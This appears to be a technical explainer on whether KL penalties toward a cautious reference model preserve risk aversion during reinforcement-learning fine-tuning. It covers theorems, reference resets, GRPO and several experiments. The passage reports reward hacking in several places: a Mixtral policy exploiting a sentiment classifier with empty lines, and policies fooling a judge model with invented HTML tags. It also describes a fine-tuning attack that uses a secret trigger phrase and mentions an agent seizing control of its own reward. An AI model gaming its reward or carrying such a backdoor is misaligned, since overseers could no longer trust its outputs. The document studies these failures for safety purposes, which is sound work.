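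| Choices in the conversation | Chance of gambling on each, separate choices | Chance of gambling on each, one character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 99.9% |

Switching to the bold character adds log 20, or about 3 nats, to the KL divergence regardless of how many choices follow, while each extra gamble adds another 0.1 to the expected reward. A test with only one choice per conversation couldn't distinguish the two reference policies.

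### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that considers far more than two characters. It uses Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the demonstrators' behavior. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^-L, which favors simpler explanations, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights. The theorem measures simplicity with K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

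Let U be the reward function that the agent maximizes, with values between 0 and 1. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the highest expected reward the agent could achieve. The theorem states that some policy earns more than v on average while satisfying

KL(policy, imitator) ≤ [K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p) + d] × log 2

Here p is the probability that the Bayesian model assigned to the history so far, d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy, and the factor log 2 converts bits to nats. The paper divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser but still true bound, and its proof supports the tighter version above. The bound contains no term for how cautious the demonstrators were.

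For every program, the proof constructs a new one that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that the demonstrators will act like the near-optimal policy. The new program is at most Delta bits longer, where Delta is the sum in the brackets, so its starting weight is at least 2^-Delta times the original's. Data about the demonstrators from before E cannot change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then.

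When E happens, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^-Delta of the total weight, so the imitator gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^-Delta times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The log-ratio of the near-optimal policy's probability to the imitator's is then at most Delta × log 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

The term K(v × p) appears because the search for a near-optimal policy needs a target at which to stop. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this term is harder to interpret than the others. Since v can be any value below the maximum, they suggest choosing one that makes the product a simple number, possibly at some loss of reward.

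If Delta were 30 bits, the divergence would be at most 20.8 nats. At beta = 0.02, the penalty would be at most 0.42, so the reckless policy would score higher than the reference if it raised the expected reward by more than 0.42.

More demonstrations barely help, because they can't rule out new events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In their proof, the event is just the arrival of a time step whose number has a short description, such as the trillionth. A policy can imitate the reference with no divergence until then and change its behavior afterward.

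Limiting total variation distance instead of KL could be much worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, so a limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability to an action that the reference never takes. A KL limit would rule this out, but only for actions to which the reference gives exactly zero probability, and language models hardly ever do that.

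### What the theorem assumes

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and real language models only approximate Bayesian prediction. The theorem also shows only that a reckless policy exists within the bound. Fine-tuning still has to find that policy, which requires an agent capable enough to work out how to earn nearly the maximum reward and to recognize when something new has happened.

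The bound also depends on the size of Delta, and Cohen and colleagues describe d as small without giving a number. If the extra code took 300 bytes, Delta would be 2,400 bits and the bound about 1,660 nats. We could conclude little from a bound that large about a single response that stays within 20 nats of the reference. But the theorem covers divergence over an agent's whole lifetime. An agent that diverges by 0.02 nats per token passes 1,660 nats after about 83,000 tokens, so the bound is more relevant to long-running agents.

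Finally, a near-optimal policy is dangerous only if earning nearly the maximum reward requires dangerous behavior. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that seizes control of its own reward, but a policy can stop being risk-averse without doing anything so extreme. If the reward is money won, a policy that earns nearly the highest possible average can't keep turning down favorable gambles.

### The Mixtral experiment

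Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusted the model's probabilities for the teacher's. After each student reply, the policy received a reward from 0 to 1, which was a small classifier's score of how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

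The researchers first tried the usual fixed per-token penalty but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a hard limit into the policy, allowing either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence over the whole conversation.

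With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to produce empty lines. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's usually was too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty lines also left room for more exchanges, each with its own reward. The policy used much of its KL budget in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, the unmodified model also predicted more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the policy produced empty lines less reliably.

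Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the limits, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies remained about as common under the 10-nat limit and became more common under the 20-nat limit. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The tuned policies were also worse teachers. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified model over the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

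A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the policy was further from real people than from the reference model. Their inference is plausible, but it rests on a judgment about the training data, not a measurement.

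The experiment supports the claim that a language model gives simple, unlikely behavior enough probability for reward training to exploit. It doesn't show that high-reward behavior is simple in general, as the researchers acknowledge, and it doesn't involve an unprecedented event. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the policy had learned too little. Rules such as "always take the larger prize" or "never ask before acting" are about as simple as silence, so reward training may find them just as easily, but the experiment included no gambles or irreversible actions.

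### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of those hypotheses. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human demonstrator what to do.

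The earlier example of clearing files from a server shows the difference. Suppose two hypotheses about the demonstrators are equally plausible.

| | Asks first | Archives | Deletes at once | Hands over to a demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | 0% | - |
| Hypothesis B | 70% | 10% | 20% | - |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 80% | 10% | 10% | - |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

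As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrators, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators never delete files at once, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator does either.

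Keeping more hypotheses makes the imitator less likely to ever discard the true one, but it also makes the imitator ask for help more often. These requests become rarer over time. In earlier work, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is finite.

The researchers couldn't test the proposal because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a large model. They suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. If every model in an ensemble learned the same mistaken tolerance for some action, the lowest probability they assigned to it would still be too high.

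A reader on a LessWrong page about the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raised a broader objection, arguing that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. A person can reward a cure for malaria without being able to imagine taking the steps to it. Another reader replied that reward is also hard to extrapolate to new situations, so imitation may not be fundamentally more limited. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection, since they expect their method to allow decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

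### Prompts outside training

The penalty also covers only the prompts used in training. In the standard objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it, both the reward and the KL divergence are averages over a training set of prompts. If that set contains only programming tasks, the objective doesn't limit how much the model's answers to questions about gambles change. Training on programming tasks can still change those answers, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt.

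Even a prompt from the intended mix may not appear in training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyzes the errors in estimating the divergence using a finite number of prompts and sampled responses. If one prompt in 10,000 involves an irreversible decision, a random set of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none.

Developers could add such prompts to the training set and give every response to them the same reward. The reference itself is then the best policy on those prompts at any positive beta. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) provides some evidence that a penalty on separate data works. Its experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and added a KL penalty on a separate collection of reference texts. In two settings, with two methods of choosing the training examples, a heavier penalty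 was associated with lower divergence on held-out data, with rank correlations between -0.90 and -0.95.

But the method that best improved scores on the reference tasks did not have the lowest divergence, so divergence is an imperfect guide to how well a model keeps its abilities. These experiments also involved no reinforcement learning. Extra prompts can preserve only the caution that the reference policy shows on those prompts.

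### Stakes the reference never saw

A reference trained to be cautious about small gambles may be less cautious about enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then tested it at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. The model could choose a safe option, representing cooperation with humans, or riskier options with larger prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option 2% of the time.

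Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples raised this to about 70%, as did tie training, a variant in which some examples have two or more equally good answers. DPO reached 52%, and activation steering, which adjusts the network's internal signals while it runs, reached 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion can carry over to astronomical stakes, but not yet consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

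Dhoot and colleagues ran the same test on their character-trained models. The table uses the best result from the 12 character descriptions they tried on each model. It combines all the other options into one and applies the rule that a reward advantage shifts the log-odds by that advantage divided by beta.

| Reference model | Safe choices at astronomical stakes | Reward advantage of the risky option that gives even odds |
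|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning or tie training | 70% | 0.85 × beta |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 52% | 0.08 × beta |
| Qwen3-8B, activation steering | 39% | None, already favors risk |
| Gemma-4-31B, character training | 96.5% | 3.3 × beta |
| Qwen3.8-27B, character training | 32% | None, already favors risk |

At beta = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.085 is enough to bring the 70% model to even odds, and the coin flip's advantage over the sure $40 is larger, at 0.1. Developers can't pay out astronomical prizes during training, so any such shift would have to carry over from smaller choices that training rewards.

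Caution doesn't always weaken as the stakes rise. The best Gemma-4-31B model chose the safe option 86% of the time at medium stakes, 89% at high stakes and 96.5% at astronomical stakes. For the Qwen3.8-27B model with the best average over the three levels, the rate fell from 45.5% to 41.5% to 31%. But Dhoot and colleagues' training prompts covered stakes from trivial to enormous, so their results are a weaker test of whether caution carries over from small gambles to large ones.

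The Gemma model was also sometimes too cautious. On questions where a CARA agent with alpha = 0.01 should accept a favorable gamble, the model chose correctly 61.5% of the time, down from 82% before training. A KL penalty toward this model would also help preserve this excess caution.

Dhoot and colleagues' sampling method probably makes their models' preferences look stronger than they are. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers more likely, and excluded the least likely ones. The KL penalty normally uses the unadjusted probabilities. If the model answers with a single token and every question is alike, correcting for temperature alone lowers the Gemma model's figure from 3.3 × beta to about 2 × beta.

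The reference model's caution probably varies from question to question. A model that makes 70% safe choices might lean slightly toward safety on every question, and a small reward advantage would then be enough to make it choose recklessly. Or it might be almost certain to choose safely on 70% of the questions and recklessly on the other 30%. A strong KL penalty toward that model would preserve its recklessness on the 30% as firmly as its caution on the rest.

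## What happens when the penalty is changed, dropped or tied to a new reference?

If the reference policy stays fixed and training converges, only the final penalty strength determines how much caution remains. In practice, training runs often stop early, replace the reference partway through or use no penalty. Replacing the reference matters most, because the losses of caution accumulate with each replacement.

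### Penalties that change during training

A developer can lower beta during training, for instance to let the model explore more once it is stable. The formula for pi* contains only the current beta, so earlier values affect the final policy only if training stops before converging at that value.

In a simple model, the log-odds of gambling rise at a rate equal to the gamble's reward advantage minus beta times their shift so far. Natural policy gradient, which measures each update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, behaves this way when there are two options. The table applies the model to the choice between $40 and the coin flip, where the advantage is 0.1 and the reference policy gambles 5% of the time. Each run lasts 70 units of time.

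| Penalty strength | Chance of gambling after 70 units | After full convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.02 throughout | 69% | 89% |
| 0.1 for 60 units, then 0.02 | 23% | 89% |
| 0.02 for 60 units, then 0.1 | 26% | 12.5% |
| No penalty | 98% | 100% |

The third and fourth runs end with similar policies, although caution is declining in the third and recovering in the fourth. A test of the final model couldn't reveal this difference, so a developer who plans to continue training needs to know the current beta as well as the test result.

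Another approach is to set a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust beta to reach it. The controller raises beta when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Ziegler and co-authors (2019), whom *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* lists among those who brought the KL penalty to language models, used such a controller.

A KL target has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If every prompt were the $40 choice, a policy trained to a target of 0.28 nats would gamble 28% of the time. If every prompt instead offered $4,000 or a coin flip for $10,000, the controller would settle on a beta 100 times higher, and the policy would still gamble 28% of the time.

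With a mixture of prompts, however, the same beta applies to all of them. Suppose 1% of prompts offer the $40 choice, and on the other 99% every response earns the same reward. Always gambling on the $40 choice then adds just under 0.03 nats to the average KL, so even a seemingly strict target of 0.03 nats per prompt allows it. Because the average stays below the target, the controller keeps lowering beta until the policy always gambles.

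### What the average divergence hides

Average KL is a poor warning sign at any beta, because changes in wording and length can add several nats per response and mask a rise of 0.03 nats. Many training programs report the average per token, which makes the rise even harder to see. For a 400-token response, 0.03 nats per prompt is 0.000075 nats per token.

Measuring the divergence separately on prompts that involve gambles solves most of this problem. The divergence over whole responses is at least as large as the divergence over the choices they express. If the policy diverges by only 0.04 nats on repeated versions of the $40 choice, it can't be gambling more than about 12.5% of the time on average. If the divergence is large, the policy may only have changed its wording, so the developer would need to count how often it gambles.

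### How GRPO changes the penalty from prompt to prompt

In GRPO, the effective strength of the KL penalty varies by prompt even when beta is fixed. The formulas in *DAPO* (2025) show that GRPO divides reward advantages by the standard deviation of their group's rewards but doesn't divide the KL penalty, so the effective strength is roughly beta times that standard deviation.

For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is sqrt(p × (1 - p)), where p is the share of a prompt's responses that pass. The effective penalty is half of beta when half the responses pass, and it shrinks as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%, to about a tenth of beta at 1% or 99%.

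This can speed up the loss of a cautious habit. Suppose a grader passes a model that acts at once and fails one that stops to ask for confirmation, because asking leaves the task unfinished. The reference acts at once 5% of the time, and beta is 0.5. As the policy asks less often, the rewards in each group become more alike, which weakens the penalty and makes asking rarer still. The table shows where training would settle, ignoring clipping. The last column assumes groups of 16.

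| Penalty | Acts at once, advantages not divided | Acts at once, advantages divided |
|---|---|---|
| KL(pi, pi_ref) | 28% | 99% |
| Swapped KL, as with K3 in the loss | 55% | 80% |

The usual version of GRPO corresponds to the 80% figure.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also help preserve caution. Multiplying the stakes by 100 multiplies both the reward advantage and the standard deviation by 100, so the division cancels the effect of the stakes. With very large groups, the ordinary KL penalty and beta = 0.1, the policy would gamble about 48% of the time on both the $40 choice and the $4,000 choice. Without the division, it would gamble 12.5% of the time on the $40 choice and practically always on the $4,000 choice. With small groups, the results also depend on the separate bias that arises because wins and losses change the group's standard deviation.

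### What happens when developers reset the reference

In a reference reset, the developer replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained. The KL divergence drops to zero at that moment, and the policy can move away again. Suppose each round converges before the next reset. The policy after round n is then

pi_n(y) ∝ pi_(n-1)(y) × exp(r(y) / beta_n)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one." Substituting the same formula for pi_(n-1), and so on back to the original reference, gives

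pi_n(y) ∝ pi_ref(y) × exp(r(y) × [1/beta_1 + 1/beta_2 + ... + 1/beta_n])

The final policy is therefore the one that a single round would produce with

1/beta_effective = 1/beta_1 + 1/beta_2 + ... + 1/beta_n

With the same beta in every round, n rounds have the same effect as one round at beta / n. For the $40 choice at beta = 0.1, the log-odds of gambling rise by 1 each round.

| Rounds completed | Chance of gambling | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original reference | Effective beta |
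|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | - | 0 | - |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.0006 | 2.99 | 0.01 |

Measuring each round separately understates how far the policy has moved. The divergences of the first three rounds add up to 0.25 nats, but the policy is then 0.87 nats from the original reference. By the tenth round the measured divergence is almost zero because the policy has hardly any caution left to lose.

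Developers can reset the reference without intending to. If a company trains a model for helpfulness, uses the result as the reference for training on code, and then uses that result as the reference for training on business tasks, it has reset the reference twice. The formula still applies when the rewards differ between stages, and the shifts r/beta from each stage add up. If the reward at every stage slightly disfavors caution, the model's caution can disappear even though no stage uses a weak KL penalty.

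Raising beta in each round limits the total loss. If beta starts at 0.1 and doubles each round, the 1/beta values always sum to less than 20, so the policy never gambles more than 28% of the time. Measuring the divergence from the original model after every round would also show the total change so far.

### Why developers reset the reference anyway

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from ProRL, a 2025 project that reset the reference policy when the reward stopped improving, to keep the KL penalty from outweighing the reward. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the reward model scored the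 trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The gains are large for three of the four models. Ackermann and colleagues also derived the beta / n result and used it to test whether resets help only by weakening the penalty. For Pythia 1B, no fixed beta matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering beta to beta / n in round n worked better than a fixed beta, but not as well as the resets.

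They explain the difference by the path training takes to the final policy. Each round pulls the policy toward weights where small changes barely affect the reward, and the reward model tends to be more accurate there. The next round starts there and stays nearby. This effect depends on training each round well past the point where the reward stops rising, so the rounds probably come close to converging. The caution lost in each round would then add up much as the formula predicts.

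The penalty strength, beta, can be misleading on its own when the reference policy is reset during training. For the Pythia 1B model, the search covered betas from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Six converged rounds at 0.3 have the same target policy as one round at 0.05, so the higher beta doesn't necessarily keep the policy closer to the original model.

The benefit of resetting the reference also depends on the task. On general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one of three Qwen models and worse for the other two. Ackermann and colleagues measured answer quality, not whether the models stayed cautious. Huang and colleagues also reset the reference when they restarted a math run from its best checkpoint, but the penalty failed to rescue that run at most of the strengths they tried.

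### Training without a penalty

Many recent projects that train models to reason use no KL penalty. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual argument. In training from human feedback, developers want to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the original. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from the original anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. *DAPO* also uses a rule that checks the final answer, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model.

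The method raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from near 0% to 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's earlier training of the same base model. In the published breakdown, the improvement over ordinary GRPO comes from other changes, such as discarding prompts where every response passes or every response fails. The breakdown doesn't include a comparison of training with and without the penalty, so the result shows that a model can learn well without the penalty, but not that removing it helps.

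*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses *DAPO*'s algorithm by default. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* lists more examples of both choices. In its math experiments, a lower beta gave higher and more stable accuracy. The penalty in those experiments pulled toward a version of the base model that favors likely answers more strongly, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary references.

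Ackermann and colleagues compared the options directly on grade-school math problems. They trained one group of models with a rule that checked the answers and another with a small language model as the judge. These are the accuracies for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Rule checks the answer | Language model judges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
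| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, policies learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With the rule, the penalty made no real difference for this model, though it lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 44%. The researchers hadn't tuned the penalty strength for these tasks, so better settings might have reduced that drop in accuracy.

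Gradient regularization, the paper's own method, penalizes policies whose reward changes sharply when their weights change slightly. It did best in both columns, which makes it promising for preventing reward hacking. But it doesn't use a reference policy, so there is no particular reason to expect it to preserve caution. If the reward correctly measures money won, a policy that always takes favorable gambles isn't exploiting any error.

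*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that training without the penalty makes it easy for the model to forget what it learned earlier. Clipping only slows the change. The version in *DAPO* removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% between one round of sampling and the next. If the model expresses its choice in a single token, the probability of gambling can still rise from 5% to over 50% in ten rounds, compared with 13 under the usual limit of 20%. *DAPO* raised the limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens could rise faster, because the usual limit reduced exploration.

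Very rare behavior grows more slowly, because the policy has to produce it before training can reward it. *DAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per round. At that rate, a reckless action with a one-in-a-million probability would appear only about once in 120 rounds, even if every prompt allowed one. A short run without a penalty may therefore leave much of the reference's caution in place, but nothing in the objective preserves it if training continues.

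### Using the reference to correct mistakes

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with corrections. After the policy answers a question, the original model receives both the question and the answer and rewrites the answer, changing as little as possible. Training then raises the probability of the rewritten version. If the answer was already good, the original model should repeat it, so the policy can move far from the original model as long as its answers remain sound.

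The researchers compared the refiner with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming. The reward leveled off under the fixed penalty, and without a constraint it rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, both the reward and the divergence from the original model kept rising. On four programming benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the refiner scored about 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with *DAPO*. *DAPO* as published has no KL penalty, so this comparison doesn't show how the refiner compares with a KL penalty.

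The refiner would probably do little for risk aversion. Its instructions are to fix errors, and accepting a favorable gamble isn't obviously an error. The method also discards any rewritten answer that doesn't earn more reward than the original. If the reward is the average payout, changing "flip the coin" to "take the $40" lowers it, so the method discards the correction. If the reward is the actual payout, the method keeps the correction only when the coin flip loses.

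### Stronger penalties on risky examples

A penalty can also vary deliberately from one example to another. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, apply this idea to supervised fine-tuning. A detector gives each batch of examples a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the weight on the KL penalty is

beta = beta_min + (beta_max - beta_min) × s

The weight on imitating the example answers is 1 - beta, so a high detector score strengthens the penalty and weakens the imitation. One version of the detector uses the model's internal activations before the model answers, and the other uses a separate language model to judge the answers.

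In three tests, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on data designed to make them unsafe. The first used 300 harmful answers, the second trained the models to obey absolutely, and the third trained them to answer harmful questions only when a secret phrase was present. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterward, as a range across the five models.

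| Test | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Risk-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 96-97% | 4-14% | 2-9% |
| Absolute obedience | 4-23% | 1-20% | 1-16% |
| Secret phrase present | 10-95% | 9-46% | 4-18% |

The fixed penalty already prevented most of the damage in the first test, where all the examples were harmful and a strong penalty was appropriate for each one. The risk-based penalty helped most in the third test, where harmful answers were mixed with refusals.

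The penalty also had a drawback in that test. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 19% of harmful requests that lacked the secret phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 3%, because the data included refusals, but with the risk-based penalty it fell only to 13%. The penalty held the model close to an imperfect reference, so the model learned less from the refusals.

The same approach could work in reinforcement learning, because the formula for pi* applies to each prompt separately. Raising beta from 0.1 to 1 on the $40 choice would lower the chance of gambling from 12.5% to 5.5%. The $4,000 choice would need a beta of 100 for the same protection, so the penalty has to grow with the stakes. The detector also has to recognize gambles. Goel and colleagues' detectors are designed to detect harmful content, so they would probably give a question about a coin flip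 a low score.

### Several references at once

A developer may have one reference that is cautious and another that is more capable. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum when the penalty is a weighted sum of the KL divergences from several references, with weights a_i that add up to one:

pi*(y) ∝ pi_ref,1(y)^a_1 × ... × pi_ref,K(y)^a_K × exp(r(y) / beta)

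The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean of the individual references, so its log-odds are the weighted average of theirs. Suppose the cautious reference gambles 5% of the time and the capable one 50%. With equal weights, the combined reference gambles 19% of the time, and training at beta = 0.1 raises this to 38%. With 80% of the weight on the cautious reference, the trained policy gambles 20% of the time. Training from the cautious reference alone gives 12.5%, so adding the capable reference makes the trained policy gamble more.

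Under the geometric mean, a response has zero probability if any reference gives it zero probability. Language models hardly ever assign exactly zero, so a reference can usually make a response less likely but not rule it out. If the cautious reference gives an action a probability of one in a billion and the capable one gives it 10%, the combined reference gives it about one in 100,000. That is still much safer than the ordinary average of about 5%, which replaces the geometric mean if the developer swaps the order of the policies in each divergence.

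A second reference could also limit the damage from resets. Suppose the developer resets one reference after every round but keeps the original cautious model as the other, with weight a. If each round converges, the total shift in the log-odds of gambling approaches the reward advantage divided by a × beta instead of growing without limit. For the $40 choice with a = 0.5 and beta = 0.1, the chance of gambling is 23% after three rounds and never exceeds 28%, compared with 51% after three rounds of ordinary resets.

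## What has been measured when cautious models are fine-tuned?

No published experiment appears to have taken a model with known risk aversion over gambles, trained it for average reward under several KL penalties, and then measured its choices, so the formula's predictions about gambles are untested. In related experiments, fine-tuning has reversed a model's choices between lotteries, even with a method that pulls the model toward its reference. Models' caution about safety changed much less when developers trained them on mathematics and code, but the KL penalty was probably too weak to explain why.

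### Does alignment training make models risk-averse?

Wang and colleagues gave six small open models the Grable-Lytton scale, a 13-question test from personal finance. In one question, a game-show contestant can choose $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. These choices score 1 to 4 points in that order, and higher totals mean more tolerance for risk. The table shows average totals when the prompt was neutral and when it asked the model to play a cautious or an aggressive investor.

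| Model | Neutral | Cautious investor | Aggressive investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |

The prompt changed the scores much more than instruction tuning did. Instruction tuning lowered the neutral scores by 4.2 and 2.1 points, while asking the instruction-tuned models to play an aggressive investor raised their scores by 22 and 17 points. Measuring the effect of training therefore requires using the same prompt before and after.

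The "average" scores under the neutral prompt are compatible with considerable risk aversion, although Wang and colleagues interpret them as risk neutrality. A risk-neutral contestant would take the 5% chance of $100,000, which is worth $5,000 on average, and score 4 points.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues refer to some models as "RLHF-aligned", but they ran no reinforcement learning. They seem to apply the label to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to imitate the larger one. The differences between the base and instruction-tuned models reflect everything their developers did between the two releases.

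Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, found a much larger effect when they did the fine-tuning themselves. The base version of Mistral 7B usually described itself as risk-neutral. They fine-tuned separate copies on data meant to make the model harmless, helpful or honest, and one copy on all three. That last copy described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its responses, invested less in a risky asset, and put more of a portfolio into Treasury notes instead of a stock index fund. Telling it to prefer risk did not easily reverse this.

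These measures don't show how risk-averse the model became. Asking a model to describe itself partly tests which words it has learned to use. In the investment task, the model had $10 and decided how much to put into an asset that was equally likely to double the money or lose it all. That is a fair bet, so an agent with even slight risk aversion should invest nothing. The amount invested therefore can't distinguish slight from extreme risk aversion.

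The fully trained model also forecast poorly. When the researchers used it to predict companies' future investment from earnings calls, its average score was 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the base model. This may be closer to hedging, a form of safety caution, than to a preference for sure payoffs. The study therefore suggests that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty can produce several kinds of caution at once. Ouyang and colleagues did not then train the cautious model for reward, so their results don't show whether its caution would last.

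### Reversing a model's choices between lotteries

Wang and colleagues' lottery questions measure risk attitudes more precisely. The utility function that best fit the instruction-tuned Llama model's choices was the Epstein-Zin formula, which economists developed for choices over time. For a single lottery, the fitted formula gives almost exactly the certainty equivalent of an agent with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), whose choices don't change when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor. At the fitted coefficient of 3.5, this agent values a coin flip between $100 and $200 at about $123. The model's choices were therefore clearly risk-averse, although its questionnaire score was average.

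How quickly a reward would remove this risk aversion depends partly on whether the model compares certainty equivalents or expected utilities. The good fit of Epstein-Zin is only weak evidence for certainty equivalents. Fitted Epstein-Zin utility predicted 94% of the model's choices and fitted CRRA utility predicted 56%, but the two rank single lotteries in the same order when they have the same coefficient, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers scaled and fitted the utilities.

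The evidence that instruction tuning makes choices more consistent also comes mainly from Llama. The published accuracies for the base and instruction-tuned Qwen models are identical to two decimal places in six of seven utility families. That is very unlikely for two models that choose differently, so the table probably contains a copying error.

Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to choose like an agent with a given utility function. One such agent was strongly risk-seeking and would value a coin flip for $100 or nothing at about $89. After training, the instruction-tuned Llama model matched this agent's choices on 98.3% of new questions.

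This experiment is close to a test of whether regularization toward a risk-averse reference preserves its risk aversion. DPO measured changes relative to a frozen copy of the original model, but the trained model's choices still reversed. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no such regularization, reached only 92.3% agreement.

Wang and colleagues don't report the beta they used for DPO, but the training labels could have overwhelmed the KL penalty at almost any reasonable value. The risk-seeking target picked its preferred option about 99.87% of the time, which under DPO implies a reward advantage of about 6.6. At beta = 0.1, this would eventually shift the log-odds by 66 nats, compared with only 1 nat in the $40 example. The experiment therefore shows that training can reverse a risk-averse model's choices, but not how much risk aversion would survive training on ordinary returns.

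The reversal also had limited effects outside the lotteries. The same risk-seeking training raised the six models' Grable-Lytton scores by only 2.6 to 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues gave versions of the base Qwen model another questionnaire, which covers financial, ethical, health, recreational and social risks. Training changed its answers about financial risks most, with smaller changes in the other four areas. If reward training has similarly narrow effects, a broad questionnaire could miss a large loss of risk aversion over money.

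### Safety caution after training on mathematics and code

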